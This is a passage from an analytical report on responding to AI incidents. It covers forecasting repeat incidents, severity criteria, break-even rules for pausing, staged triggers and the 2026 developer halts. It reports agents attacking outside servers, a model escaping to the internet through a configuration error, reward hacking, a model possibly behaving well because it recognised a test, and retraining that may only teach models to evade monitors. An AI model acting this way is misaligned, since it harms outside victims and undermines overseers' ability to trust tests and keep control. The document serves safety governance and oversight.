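A bot's good forecasting record on ordinary questions may not carry over to AI incidents. When a bot forecasts an election, it can read polls and news reports and look up how similar elections turned out, and developers can train it on thousands of questions with known answers. Nobody has a comparable collection of AI disasters. Most of the evidence about an incident is in the developer's private records, which a bot can't find by searching the web. A bot that runs on the model behind the incident may also share that model's blind spots.

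Scoring makes the problem worse because it barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% gets 0.000001. Over 300 questions, that difference is too small to notice among ordinary forecasting errors. But if the event is a disaster, a tenfold error in its probability could greatly change how much a developer should spend on preventing it.

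Human forecasters have the same weakness. Most of the evidence for their skill comes from geopolitical questions settled within two years, and in one large project the average question was open for 214 days. A forecast of whether an incident will recur within six months at least covers a period over which people have shown some skill, unlike a forecast for 2100. AI forecasters are probably most useful here for quickly producing a first estimate, listing similar past events and pointing out contradictions between a person's forecasts.

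### Objections to putting numbers on incidents

Critics can fairly object that serious incidents are too rare to test whether the forecasts are any good. Suppose ten developers each have an incident, and none has a serious repeat in the following six months. This would happen 35% of the time if each had a 10% chance of a repeat, and 66% of the time if each had a 4% chance. The result therefore favours 4% over 10% by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.9.

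Forecasters can get more practice by predicting smaller, more frequent events whose outcomes are known within weeks, such as how many control near misses a developer will record next month or what share of reruns will show the behaviour seen in an incident. Forecasters who do badly on these questions shouldn't be trusted with larger ones, but even those who do well may be wrong about disasters, which can have different causes.

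Conditional forecasts are even harder to check, because only one of the conditions comes true. If the developer installs the fix, nobody will learn whether the 10% forecast for doing nothing was right. Rosenberg and colleagues list this lack of feedback as a limitation of their study. They also found signs that people are poor at predicting their own reactions. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but several later lowered their forecasts because policymakers had started paying attention.

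A forecast can also change the outcome. If a developer fixes a fault because of a 10% forecast and nothing happens, the forecaster looks like an alarmist. If the developer drops its precautions because of a 1% forecast, the forecast may help to cause the event. Stating which response each forecast assumes solves most of this problem. If the 10% forecast assumed that the developer would do nothing, a good outcome after the fix doesn't show that the forecast was too high. The forecaster should also record the probability before the developer decides how to respond, and not change the assumed response afterwards.

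Good evidence supports the objection about false precision. When concerned participants thought for an hour instead of ten minutes about the escalating disasters, their median forecast of catastrophe fell from 37% to 17%. The first figure was above their starting point and the second below it, so the same disasters went from raising their forecast to lowering it. The median also hides how much they disagreed. After the hour, individual answers still ranged from 6% to 90%, perhaps because some people imagined an AI that nobody could stop and others imagined governments finally acting.

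Dropping the numbers would only make the disagreement harder to see, though. Two people who both call a repeat "unlikely" may mean 5% and 30%. It is better to publish the range and the reasons along with the median. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is for and against an event happening. An analyst can turn the answers into a lower figure, called belief, and an upper one, called plausibility. For example, if 5% of the weight of evidence supports a serious repeat, 70% counts against it and 25% is uninformative, belief is 5% and plausibility is 30%. A developer who sees only a forecast of 10% can't tell whether it comes from a long record of similar incidents or from a guess. A range as wide as 5% to 30% would suggest that another week of investigation might be worth more than another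 forecast.

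## Deciding how severe an incident is and how fast to act

The system behind an incident may still be running while investigators spend another week investigating, so someone has to judge how severe and how urgent the incident is before anyone knows what caused it. An incident can be severe without being urgent, for example if the developer has already switched the system off. A minor incident may need action within the hour if the agent is still running.

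### What severity scales measure

The most detailed recent attempt to grade AI incidents comes from Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They wanted to know which incidents need an international response, and borrowed many of their measures from public health, finance and computer security. Their work covers five things that a severity scale can measure:

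| What the scale measures | Question for the assessor | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | How bad is the worst damage of any one kind? | Five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe, catastrophic |
| Reach | How many people, organisations or countries does it affect? | EU rules for financial firms count more than 100,000 clients, or two or more member states |
| Reversibility | How much of the damage is permanent? | A fraction from 0 (none) to 1 (all) |
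| Recurrence | Has the same root cause produced another incident recently? | A related incident within 30 to 90 days |
| Loss of oversight | Can the developer confirm that it is able to correct or stop the system? | Yes or no |

A scale based on harm alone ranks warning shots too low, because a warning shot is an event that people survive. It would put AISI's July incident at the bottom, for example, because investigators found no resulting harm. Gomez and colleagues find the same weakness in California's SB 53. The law counts the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer might detect the theft but never learn what the thief did with the weights.

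Reversibility is hard to judge because an assessor has to ask whether anyone can halt the harmful process, whether the developer can regain control, whether engineers can restore the technical systems, and whether society can return to its earlier state. Halting the process may take hours, but it may take years to learn whether public trust has recovered. If someone poisons a model's training data, for example, the developer can quickly block the source but may have to retrain the model to remove the effects.

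Gomez and colleagues recommend starting with the worst case that fits the first report and lowering the severity rating as evidence comes in. They take the reasoning from environmental economics. When an action may do permanent damage and its consequences are uncertain, waiting has value because people can still change course once they know more. The worst case has to fit the first report because people can imagine a permanent catastrophe for any incident.

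### Eight criteria and ten test cases

The paper arranges eight criteria in a flowchart, which an assessor works through in this order:

1. Was AI a cause, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Does a legal exclusion apply, such as one for military systems?
3. Has an AI system given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Have the weights of a dangerous model got out? Is the developer unable to confirm that it can correct or stop the system? A single yes means immediate escalation, even if nobody has been hurt.
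4. Does the incident share a root cause with another recent one? If so, the assessor adds their harms together.
5. Has any one kind of harm reached Level 4, "severe"?
6. Does stopping its spread require action in more than one country?
7. Does permanent damage in one country have consequences in others?
8. Was it a near miss that could have reached Level 4 and could happen to other developers?

Answering yes to the fifth, sixth or seventh question normally leads to escalation, which means that countries should coordinate a response. Answering yes only to the eighth leads to an alert to share information. The assessor discards all other incidents, though a developer or a national government may still need to act on them.

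The third criterion resembles the public health rule that a country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of a single case of smallpox without waiting to see how many people fall ill.

The researchers ran ten incidents through the flowchart, which produced five escalations, two alerts and three discards. They then changed details to see which ones altered the result.

| Incident | Result | Main reason | Effect of changing a detail |
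|---|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude for espionage | Escalate | Severe harm to infrastructure in several countries | Similar attacks using other companies' models would add further reasons |
| Users made sexual images of real people with Grok | Escalate | Harm in at least 12 countries | An assessment made after the images stopped spreading might miss this |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed its database | Alert | Near miss, fixed within hours | Escalate if someone had used the exposed access to make payments |
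| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Deaths, across borders | A rise among children would strengthen the case |
| An agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code | Alert | One victim, but a hazard if it spread | A series of such attacks would probably escalate |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed AI role | Escalate at once if AI had helped to make the poison |
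| Israel's military reportedly used AI to choose targets in Gaza | Discard | Military exclusion | None |
| OpenAI allegedly did not tell police about a future school shooter's chats | Discard | AI was not a cause | Full assessment if the chatbot had encouraged the attacker |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign | Escalate | Severe harm once the assessor combined linked incidents | Each variation strengthened the case |
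| A Russian-linked network seeded chatbots' training data | Escalate | Severe harm that is hard to undo | Each variation strengthened the case |

The details that moved an incident across a boundary were mostly ones an assessor might not have on the first day. The ricin case went from discard to immediate escalation depending on whether AI had helped, and the police and OpenAI held the records that would show this. The researchers therefore ask whether the flowchart needs a "hold for investigation" result for suspected weapons cases. It probably does, because a case with key facts still unknown should not be treated like one that has been ruled out.

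The military case is the clearest failure because it was probably the most harmful of the ten incidents, yet the exclusion removed it before anyone assessed the harm. The researchers applied the exclusions in existing law rather than proposing their own, and they suggest at least referring excluded cases elsewhere.

These tests do not measure how accurate the criteria are. The team that designed the flowchart also applied it, and there is no independent standard for the right answers. The researchers acknowledge that other assessors might judge the cases differently, and their own write-ups disagree in places. They put the psychological harm case at Level 4 in one account but write in another that it never reached that level.

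Only one of the ten, the agent that attacked a volunteer, closely resembles the incidents of summer 2026. The third criterion would matter most for those incidents, and its answer can change within days. On 20 July, when OpenAI had just linked the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, it might have been unable to confirm that it could stop all of them. It probably could have confirmed this once it had deactivated the main model, and the attack's rating would then have depended on its harm and reach. An assessor should record when each answer was true and keep the highest rating on file.

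### A rule for acting before the investigation ends

A severity rating does not settle whether to keep the system running while the investigation continues. A simple expected-cost calculation can help. It needs five numbers:

- *p*, the probability that the dangerous explanation is true
- *h*, the chance of a serious repeat on any one day if it is true
- *t*, the number of days needed to find out
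- *L*, the loss from a serious repeat
- *C*, the cost of pausing until then

If the dangerous explanation is true, running the system for *t* more days brings about *h* × *t* serious repeats on average. Each costs *L*, and the explanation is true with probability *p*, so the expected loss from carrying on is *p* × *h* × *t* × *L*. The developer should pause if

p × h × t × L > C

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *h* is 1%, *t* is 14 days, *L* is 1,000 and *C* is 20, with losses and costs in the same units. The break-even probability is

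p = 20 / (0.01 × 14 × 1,000) = 20 / 140 ≈ 14%

The developer should pause if it thinks the dangerous explanation is more than about 14% likely, so it can be right to pause over an explanation that is probably false. In the earlier example of likelihood ratios, the investigator's estimate went from 10% to 36% and back to 10%. The investigator would have paused after the first test and restarted after the second.

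The multiplication slightly overstates the risk, because it allows for several repeats. If the first one would end the matter, the chance of it within 14 days is 1 − 0.99¹⁴, or about 13%, and the break-even probability rises to about 15%. Errors in the other inputs matter far more:

| Change to the example | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| The loss is 10,000 instead of 1,000 | 1.4% |
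| Pausing costs 100 instead of 20 | 71% |
| The daily chance of a repeat is 0.1% instead of 1% | Above 100%, so never pause |

The daily chance of a repeat is usually the hardest number to estimate, and a tenfold error in it can reverse the decision. Two people who disagree about a pause should compare their estimates of each input, because they may agree about the model and disagree only about how often it will have an opportunity to cause harm.

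If each day of pausing costs the same amount, the length of the investigation, *t*, doesn't change the break-even probability, because doubling *t* doubles both sides of the formula. A longer investigation strengthens the case for pausing only when most of the cost comes from the act of stopping, however long the pause lasts.

The rule also does not account for who bears the loss. The developer bears the cost of a pause, but most of the harm may fall on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face. If only 200 of the 1,000 units of loss would fall on the developer, and it ignores the rest, it will not pause until *p* reaches 71%.

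A pause also does less good if a less careful company takes the lead in the meantime, and a developer may count falling behind competitors as part of *C*. An agreement to pause together would lower *C* for everyone.

Stopping agents can also destroy information, because they may reveal what they are trying to do if they keep running. That is a reason to copy the records first and study the model in a sealed environment, but a poor reason to leave it connected to other people's systems.

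Most importantly, this leaves out the options a developer usually has between pausing and carrying on. Suppose that cutting off the agents' internet access would remove 80% of the danger and cost 5 units instead of 20. This would be better than doing nothing if *p* exceeds 5 / (0.8 × 140), or about 4.5%. A full pause would remove the remaining 20% of the danger for another 15 units, which is worthwhile only if *p* exceeds 15 / (0.2 × 140), or about 54%. With these numbers, the partial measure is best across most of the range in which people are likely to disagree.

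### How fast events move

Responders can't judge an incident's severity or urgency until somebody notices it, and much may have happened by then. In July the agents acted within hours, OpenAI took days to discover what they had done, and the outside investigation took weeks. According to MeriTalk, participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. NIST plans new guidance but has set no deadlines for it.

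Stock exchanges have already faced this problem. In the Flash Crash of 2010, trading programs reacting to one another erased nearly a trillion dollars of market value within fifteen minutes. Regulators responded with market-wide circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far. Gomez and colleagues note that people still disagree about who or what caused the crash. The circuit breakers work anyway, because price movements alone trigger them.

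Another reason to act fast is that AI abilities are growing quickly. METR measures the length of the tasks an AI model can complete with a given reliability, based on how long they take a skilled person. AISI and Anthropic both estimated in 2026 that this length was doubling roughly every four months, although METR considers its measurements of the longest tasks unreliable.

At that rate, the length grows by about 8% during a two-week investigation. Over the seven months between Anthropic's January incident and its discovery, it would have more than tripled. In a year it grows eightfold, so a rule that takes a year to write may rest on evidence about much weaker systems. A model that can work for longer without help has more chances to get past the barriers that stopped an earlier one, although task length does not itself measure danger. Growing ability is therefore a better reason for detecting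 incidents sooner and revising standards often than for shortening any one investigation.

### The swine flu vaccination programme of 1976

When the break-even probability is 14%, about six in seven pauses made at that threshold will turn out to have been unnecessary because the alarm was false. The US government took a similar risk with a vaccine in 1976.

In February 1976, laboratories found a new strain of influenza among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), written by two of the officials who led the response, reports that blood tests showed the virus had passed between people and infected more than 200 recruits, and that nobody under 50 had antibodies to it. But searches of the surrounding area found no other cases.

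The government also had to decide quickly, because manufacturers grew vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, after which they could not have resumed production for several months. In March, Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control, recommended making enough vaccine for the whole population and starting a national vaccination programme. He argued in his memo that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". One member of the expert committee wanted to stockpile the vaccine instead. President Gerald Ford accepted Sencer's plan.

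The programme began in October and vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks. According to Discover Magazine's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak*, more than 450 of them, or about 1 in 100,000, then developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. A few people develop the syndrome every year without any vaccine, but experts concluded that there were more cases than expected. Officials stopped the programme on 16 December, and the pandemic never came.

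The programme had a budget of only $137 million, but it damaged trust in public health, according to *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), an interview with the physician Harvey Fineberg. Sencer lost his job. In his memo, he had weighed unnecessary spending against unnecessary deaths and left out the possibility that the vaccine itself would injure people.

The fact that no pandemic came does not prove that the decision was wrong, just as a safe return would not have proved that launching Challenger was right. Sencer and Millar still argue that officials should err towards overreaction when lives are at stake. They had a personal interest in defending the programme, but they concede that the decision to start vaccinating on the evidence from Fort Dix alone deserves serious debate.

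Richard Neustadt and Fineberg studied the programme for the government. *Reflections*, a chapter of their 1978 account, makes the better criticism, which is that Sencer had combined two decisions under one deadline. Manufacturing the vaccine was urgent because of the roosters, but the decision to inject everyone could have waited beyond March. Ford could have ordered the vaccine and announced that vaccination would start only after a second outbreak of a stated size.

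Officials answered that the disease might spread faster than they could vaccinate. Some sceptics in state governments later claimed that they could have planned and completed vaccination within two months of a new outbreak. The programme's actual pace gives some reason to doubt them. At 4.5 million people a week, two months would have covered fewer than 40 million of some 200 million Americans. A visible outbreak would surely have sped up vaccination, but nobody knows by how much. Waiting for a trigger was still a reasonable option, and the WHO chose to wait and see. However, according to *WHO Knows Best?* (Dehner, 2010), its decision reflected the limited capacity of its member states.

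Health officials also refused to estimate the probability of a pandemic, and were proud of it. They told Ford that a pandemic was possible but that its probability was "unknown". By summer there had been no further outbreaks, but Ford had no earlier estimate to revise and so no clear reason to change course.

### Staged measures and triggers agreed in advance

Developers can avoid Sencer's mistake by separating the steps that are urgent and easy to undo from those that can wait. Saving records and cutting off an agent's network access are like making the vaccine, because they keep options open and have little downside. Publicly accusing a model of scheming, or deleting it, is more like injecting the vaccine, which is harder to undo and can wait.

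*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes classes of response to much more serious events, in which regaining control would be extremely costly. The lowest class includes closer monitoring, isolation and automatic shutdown switches. The middle one includes shutting down parts of a national network. The highest could mean cutting power to critical infrastructure and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

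Within each class, Gruetzemacher recommends handling accidents with circuit breakers that engineers install beforehand and can quickly reset. A system that deliberately resists control adapts, so Gruetzemacher recommends a planned series of increasingly strong measures and removing the threat before relaxing any of them. This distinction makes sense, but responders often won't know in the first hours which kind of event they face. They should start with automatic measures that help in both cases and leave them in place until they know more.

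Agreeing on triggers in advance has two advantages. Nobody has to win an argument during the emergency, and people choose the standard before they know whose product it will delay. The trigger has to be something that staff can observe. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, warn that legal tests such as an infringement of fundamental rights are hard to apply under time pressure, and suggest choosing measurable substitutes beforehand. A developer's list might include these, which are illustrative:

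- An agent contacts a system outside its permitted list. Software stops the run and blocks network access for similar runs until a person has reviewed the record.
- A second incident with the same apparent cause occurs within 90 days. Investigators assess the two together, and that type of task stops.
- Staff cannot confirm within an hour that they are able to stop every copy of an agent. They shut down all runs of that model.
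- Investigators have not ruled out the dangerous explanation by day 14. The restrictions stay in place unless a named executive, outside the team that built the model, lifts them in writing.

A fixed time window can miss slow patterns. When Gomez and colleagues tested their flowchart on the Russian influence campaign, they noticed that a long gap between two linked incidents would break the chain, and the flowchart had no way to reopen it when new evidence connected the two.

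Minor violations may be too common for each to trigger a halt. For harms that occur all the time, the paper recommends setting a normal level and acting when the rate rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud. If a developer usually records ten minor violations a week, and they occur independently, an alarm set at 20 would go off by chance in only about one week in 290. Violations by agents that share a model or a message board are not independent, so the alarm would go off by chance more often. The developer would also have to count violations per run, or growing use of the agents would set off the alarm.

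Triggers also go out of date. A trigger written for a single agent may not cover a thousand agents working together, so a developer should review the list whenever it deploys a much more capable model. Staff may also learn to describe events in ways that avoid a trigger, much as NASA's managers redefined erosion as acceptable, so someone outside the team should check a sample of the events that almost met one.

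Anyone who sets a trigger for tightening restrictions also needs to set one for relaxing them. In 1976 an adviser asked Sencer, in effect, what evidence would make officials change course, and what they would do instead. *Reflections* recommends that decision-makers get a detailed answer to this question before they commit themselves, especially when experts will not give probabilities. Congress's auditors likewise recommended in 1977 that health officials set points at which to formally reconsider any decision based on very limited data. On the first day of an AI incident, a developer could write down which test results would justify lifting the restrictions, which would justify extending them, and when it will consider both options.

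## What the developer does: stop, repair and restart

Conditions for lifting restrictions matter only if the developer imposes restrictions in the first place. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued in a 2024 essay that it might not, even after catching a model trying to escape. He imagined a company whose models already do nearly all of its research. One of them obviously tries to escape, and alarmed staff ask the company to stop using it. Shlegeris thought the staff could easily lose the argument.

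Their colleagues could answer that models often do strange things, and that one copy among millions will sooner or later act out a scene from science fiction. They could train the model not to do it again and point out that it had stopped. Shutting the model down would also deprive the company of most of its research capacity while rivals kept theirs. Shlegeris therefore expected the evidence to persuade mainly people who already feared misalignment. Other researchers thought a sufficiently blatant attempt would be enough of a warning.

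The incidents of 2026 were a milder test than the one he imagined, since the agents were mostly trying to finish tasks or raise their scores. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work but kept using models that had misbehaved. OpenAI deactivated the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered the other attacking agents, later read the evidence for the outside investigators. At the end of August, some of Anthropic's partners still had access to Mythos 5 without its filters against hacking.

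### The halts of 2026

Most of the halts affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. The main sources are the companies' own accounts, including OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| When (2026) | What stopped | Trigger | Length | Condition for restarting | Who verified it |
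|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 20 July | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | More secure research environments and wider monitoring | OpenAI |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The attack, and signs that Astra might reach the Critical level of hacking ability | More than two weeks | Safeguards that worked, and more evidence of alignment from smaller runs | OpenAI |
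| From 7 August | OpenAI: Astra work that fell short of a new security standard | The same signs about Astra | Varied, with much of it still on hold on 18 August | A move to environments that met the standard | OpenAI |
| July–August | Anthropic: external hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own | The break-ins it disclosed on 30 July | Over by 31 August | New safeguards, and a commitment by outside testers to follow set practices | Anthropic |
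| July–August | Anthropic: higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | The same break-ins | Several weeks, with some still on hold on 31 August | New monitoring, or a manual review | Anthropic |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI: training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | A research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access | 11 days | Security tests, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems | OpenAI |
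| Late September | OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Poor results in internal tests | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead | An internal standard for staying within scope and describing work accurately | OpenAI |

Reports differ on when the September pause began. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the model's escape to 2 September. But according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which suggests the pause began on 20 September. The company did not announce the restart until 23 October.

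Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, relayed a New York Times report that the model had not met OpenAI's safety standards. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said more mildly in Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work to users.

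InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian account of the November launch, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is at the Critical level for hacking and is OpenAI's first public model rated "High" for speeding up AI development. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters. These measures can limit what the model does to other people's systems, but they aren't evidence that it stays within its task any better than the model OpenAI withheld.

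### What to stop, and what to keep running

On 20 July, OpenAI first shut down the service in which models in training ran code. It also stopped other research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then restored a more limited way of running code and reviewed each type of work separately. Choosing which runs to stop based on what the models could do is a good approach, because a developer can remove the agents' means of attacking again before it knows why they attacked.

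Some work has to continue so that the developer can test its repairs. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), most of the computing power that Astra-class models used between 20 July and 6 August went to runs intended to test security and safety improvements. When OpenAI later moved work to more secure environments, it prioritized safety and alignment research. Exempting such work is risky because a developer can label a lot of ordinary training as safety testing, and in this case OpenAI's own staff decided which runs qualified.

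OpenAI also set a rule for when staff should stop in future. If its monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which NASA failed to do before the Challenger launch.

A partial halt can leave the total amount of work almost unchanged. OpenAI restricted Astra further on 7 August, after concluding that it could not rule out the Critical level. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. It follows that the other models started with nearly three times Astra's allocation and that the total fell by only about 2%.

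Whether that is a weakness depends on the purpose of the halt. If the danger came from Astra's unusual hacking ability, moving the chips to weaker models removed it. If the purpose was to slow AI development until safety research caught up, the August restrictions achieved very little. During the July pause, by contrast, OpenAI reports that the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while its teams rebuilt their working methods.

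### Repairing the cause or the symptom

Training a model not to repeat what it did may leave the cause in place. Suppose a model attacks outsiders because it has learned to pursue a high score by any available means. Training that penalises attacks in hacking tests could remove this tendency, or it could teach the model to avoid attacks only in anything resembling a hacking test. The model would behave well on the original test in either case, so repeating that test would not show which had happened.

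Training on similar situations can make passing the test much weaker evidence of a real repair. In an invented example, an investigator thinks a repair is equally likely to have removed the cause of a fault or only its symptom. A properly repaired model passes the test 95% of the time. If a model that still has the fault passes 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability of a real repair from 50% to about 83%. But if training on similar situations has taught the faulty model to pass 90% of the time, a pass raises it only to about 51%.

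A test described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) has this problem. OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI had trained Astra to respect safety restrictions more reliably. That was sensible, but it makes good behaviour in a copy of the July incident weaker evidence about behaviour in other situations.

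AISI's simulation gave the opposite ranking, and Astra completed attacks outside its task much more often than Sol did. Astra would have completed hardly any of them, however skilled it was, if it had lost its willingness to attack outsiders. OpenAI's result may be correct for the situations OpenAI tested but a poor guide to the ones AISI chose.

Astra may also have recognised OpenAI's test as a test. Transformer describes the model as remarkably aware of being evaluated, so it may behave well in order to pass. If a developer keeps retraining a model until the alarms stop, the model may have stopped misbehaving, or the monitors may no longer catch it. Anthropic worried about this when it added a new monitor to its training environments, and modified the monitor so that training would not reward the model for evading it. Anthropic also discovered that it had accidentally trained on models'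 written reasoning in some earlier runs. It tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Nate Soares co-wrote, is harsher, arguing that AI companies don't find out what went wrong and merely retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. NASA, by contrast, traced the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967 to a probable cause, a damaged wire near a leaking coolant line, and worked out why the fire had spread and why the crew couldn't get out. Its engineers could do this because they understood every component of the spacecraft, and nobody understands a large AI model that well.

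Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* is more hopeful. It argues that even if nobody can reliably build an aligned model, developers can learn to catch and correct a misaligned one, as bumpers on a bowling lane keep the ball out of the gutter. The comparison leaves out the main difficulty, which is that a model may learn how developers check for misalignment and evade those checks.

Developers can sometimes remove the cause of a bad behaviour without understanding the whole model. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed during training that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that never mentioned one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training instead of penalising the notes. It returned to a version from before the model had picked up these habits and changed the training environments that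 had encouraged them.

In April Anthropic went further and froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as rewards that a model could get by cheating, and put them back only after repairing them. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use. The break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July came after this serious attempt to remove one of their suspected causes. Anthropic thinks the effort may have prevented worse incidents. Its experiments with a model deliberately trained to cheat give that some support, but it can't know how its released models would have behaved without this work.

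### Evidence that would justify a restart

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how leading developers' safety policies already set conditions for halting development when their protections are inadequate. A developer could presumably restart once the protections are adequate, but somebody has to decide when that is. Other dangerous industries use safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A developer could write one to justify a restart, and outsiders could then dispute particular steps in the argument.

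The strongest test results would come from situations that the people making the repair had never seen. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model with only its symptoms repaired passes 60% of unfamiliar tests, while a properly repaired one passes 95%. Passing tests in five different situations would raise the probability of a real repair from 50% to about 91%. This assumes that the results are independent, which would not be true of five versions of the same hacking exercise.

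The number of trials matters too. If OpenAI ran its ExploitGym test on Astra 100 times without a failure, the true failure rate under those conditions could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean about 300 attempted attacks among 10,000 agents.

A restart case for an agent incident should include:

- The fault that caused the halt, and the evidence that the repair removed it. Ideally, researchers would train one version with the suspected cause and one without it, and compare them.
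- Results from new situations, with the number of trials.
- Some reason to think that the model would behave the same way if it did not suspect a test.
- The judgement of an outside body that saw the evidence before the restart and is free to publish its disagreement.
- The events that would make the developer stop again.

OpenAI's restart in October met part of this standard. The company had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and barred internet access during frontier training. Trying to defeat a repair is a much better test than repeating the original failure. OpenAI concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity", so a more difficult one may exist. The exercise tested whether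 agents could get out, but did little to explain why the September model had taken the opportunity.

The outside check is the weakest part of the record. In their August and September posts, the companies don't name any outside body that approved a restart. One flaw that METR and Redwood found in their earlier pilot could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The assessments OpenAI announced in November may help with future restarts, although Inc. Russia notes that Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance.

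### A costly response or a brief interruption

The companies did give things up. The best evidence is that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship product, after its own tests went badly and without pressure from a new victim. OpenAI also estimates that its expanded monitoring uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use, and that extra use continues after a pause ends. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring, months before it knew about its incidents, and its product teams had stopped work on most new features.

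Idle chips would also have been expensive. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors used for most AI work. At an assumed price of $2 an hour each, leaving 100,000 GPUs unused for two weeks would cost about $67 million. OpenAI avoided most of this kind of cost in August by using the chips for other work.

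The case against the companies is that they paused only briefly, decided for themselves when to resume, and in OpenAI's case soon had to stop again. OpenAI released Astra 44 days after disclosing the Hugging Face attack. It restarted its largest run on 28 August under new security requirements, and about three weeks later another model got out through a configuration error. We can't conclude that the large run caused this, or that a longer pause would have prevented it. But OpenAI had judged its research environments ready, and then had to halt its most capable models and look for more flaws.

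A short pause can be acceptable, depending on what the developer needs to do during it. Two weeks may be enough to close a network connection but far too little to find out why hundreds of agents joined an attack. OpenAI's July pause ended before the outside investigators had finished their work, so the decision to end it can't have depended on their findings. The company kept its largest run on hold until two days after it published its technical report and METR published the outside investigation, which is more defensible.

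If Shlegeris meant that developers would carry on as before, he was therefore wrong, but his doubts about the repair were better founded. Both companies treated the misbehaviour as something they could correct while continuing development, and much of the evidence that they had succeeded came from their own tests. He was also right about the pressure from rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes competition as the main obstacle to slowing down, even though the breach had shaken OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, enough that he suggested the industry might have to pace itself.

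His scenario is also getting closer. Until June 2026, coding agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its human staff worked. By mid-August they were running for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Running time is not the same as useful research, and people still set the priorities. But a company that halts its agents now loses much more of its research capacity than it would have in the spring, so the next decision to stop will probably be harder.

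## Reporting the incident to authorities, victims and the public

While a developer decides whether to halt its agents, other people have to make their own decisions without the developer's information. A company whose servers an agent entered has to close the route and save its logs, so it needs to know which servers the agent entered, when, and with whose credentials. It can do both without knowing why the agent entered. An authority needs to know whether the agents are still running and who else is at risk. Other developers need to know how the agents got out, because their own tests may have the same flaw. The public needs enough information to judge how well the developer is handling the incident, but can usually wait until the flaw is fixed.

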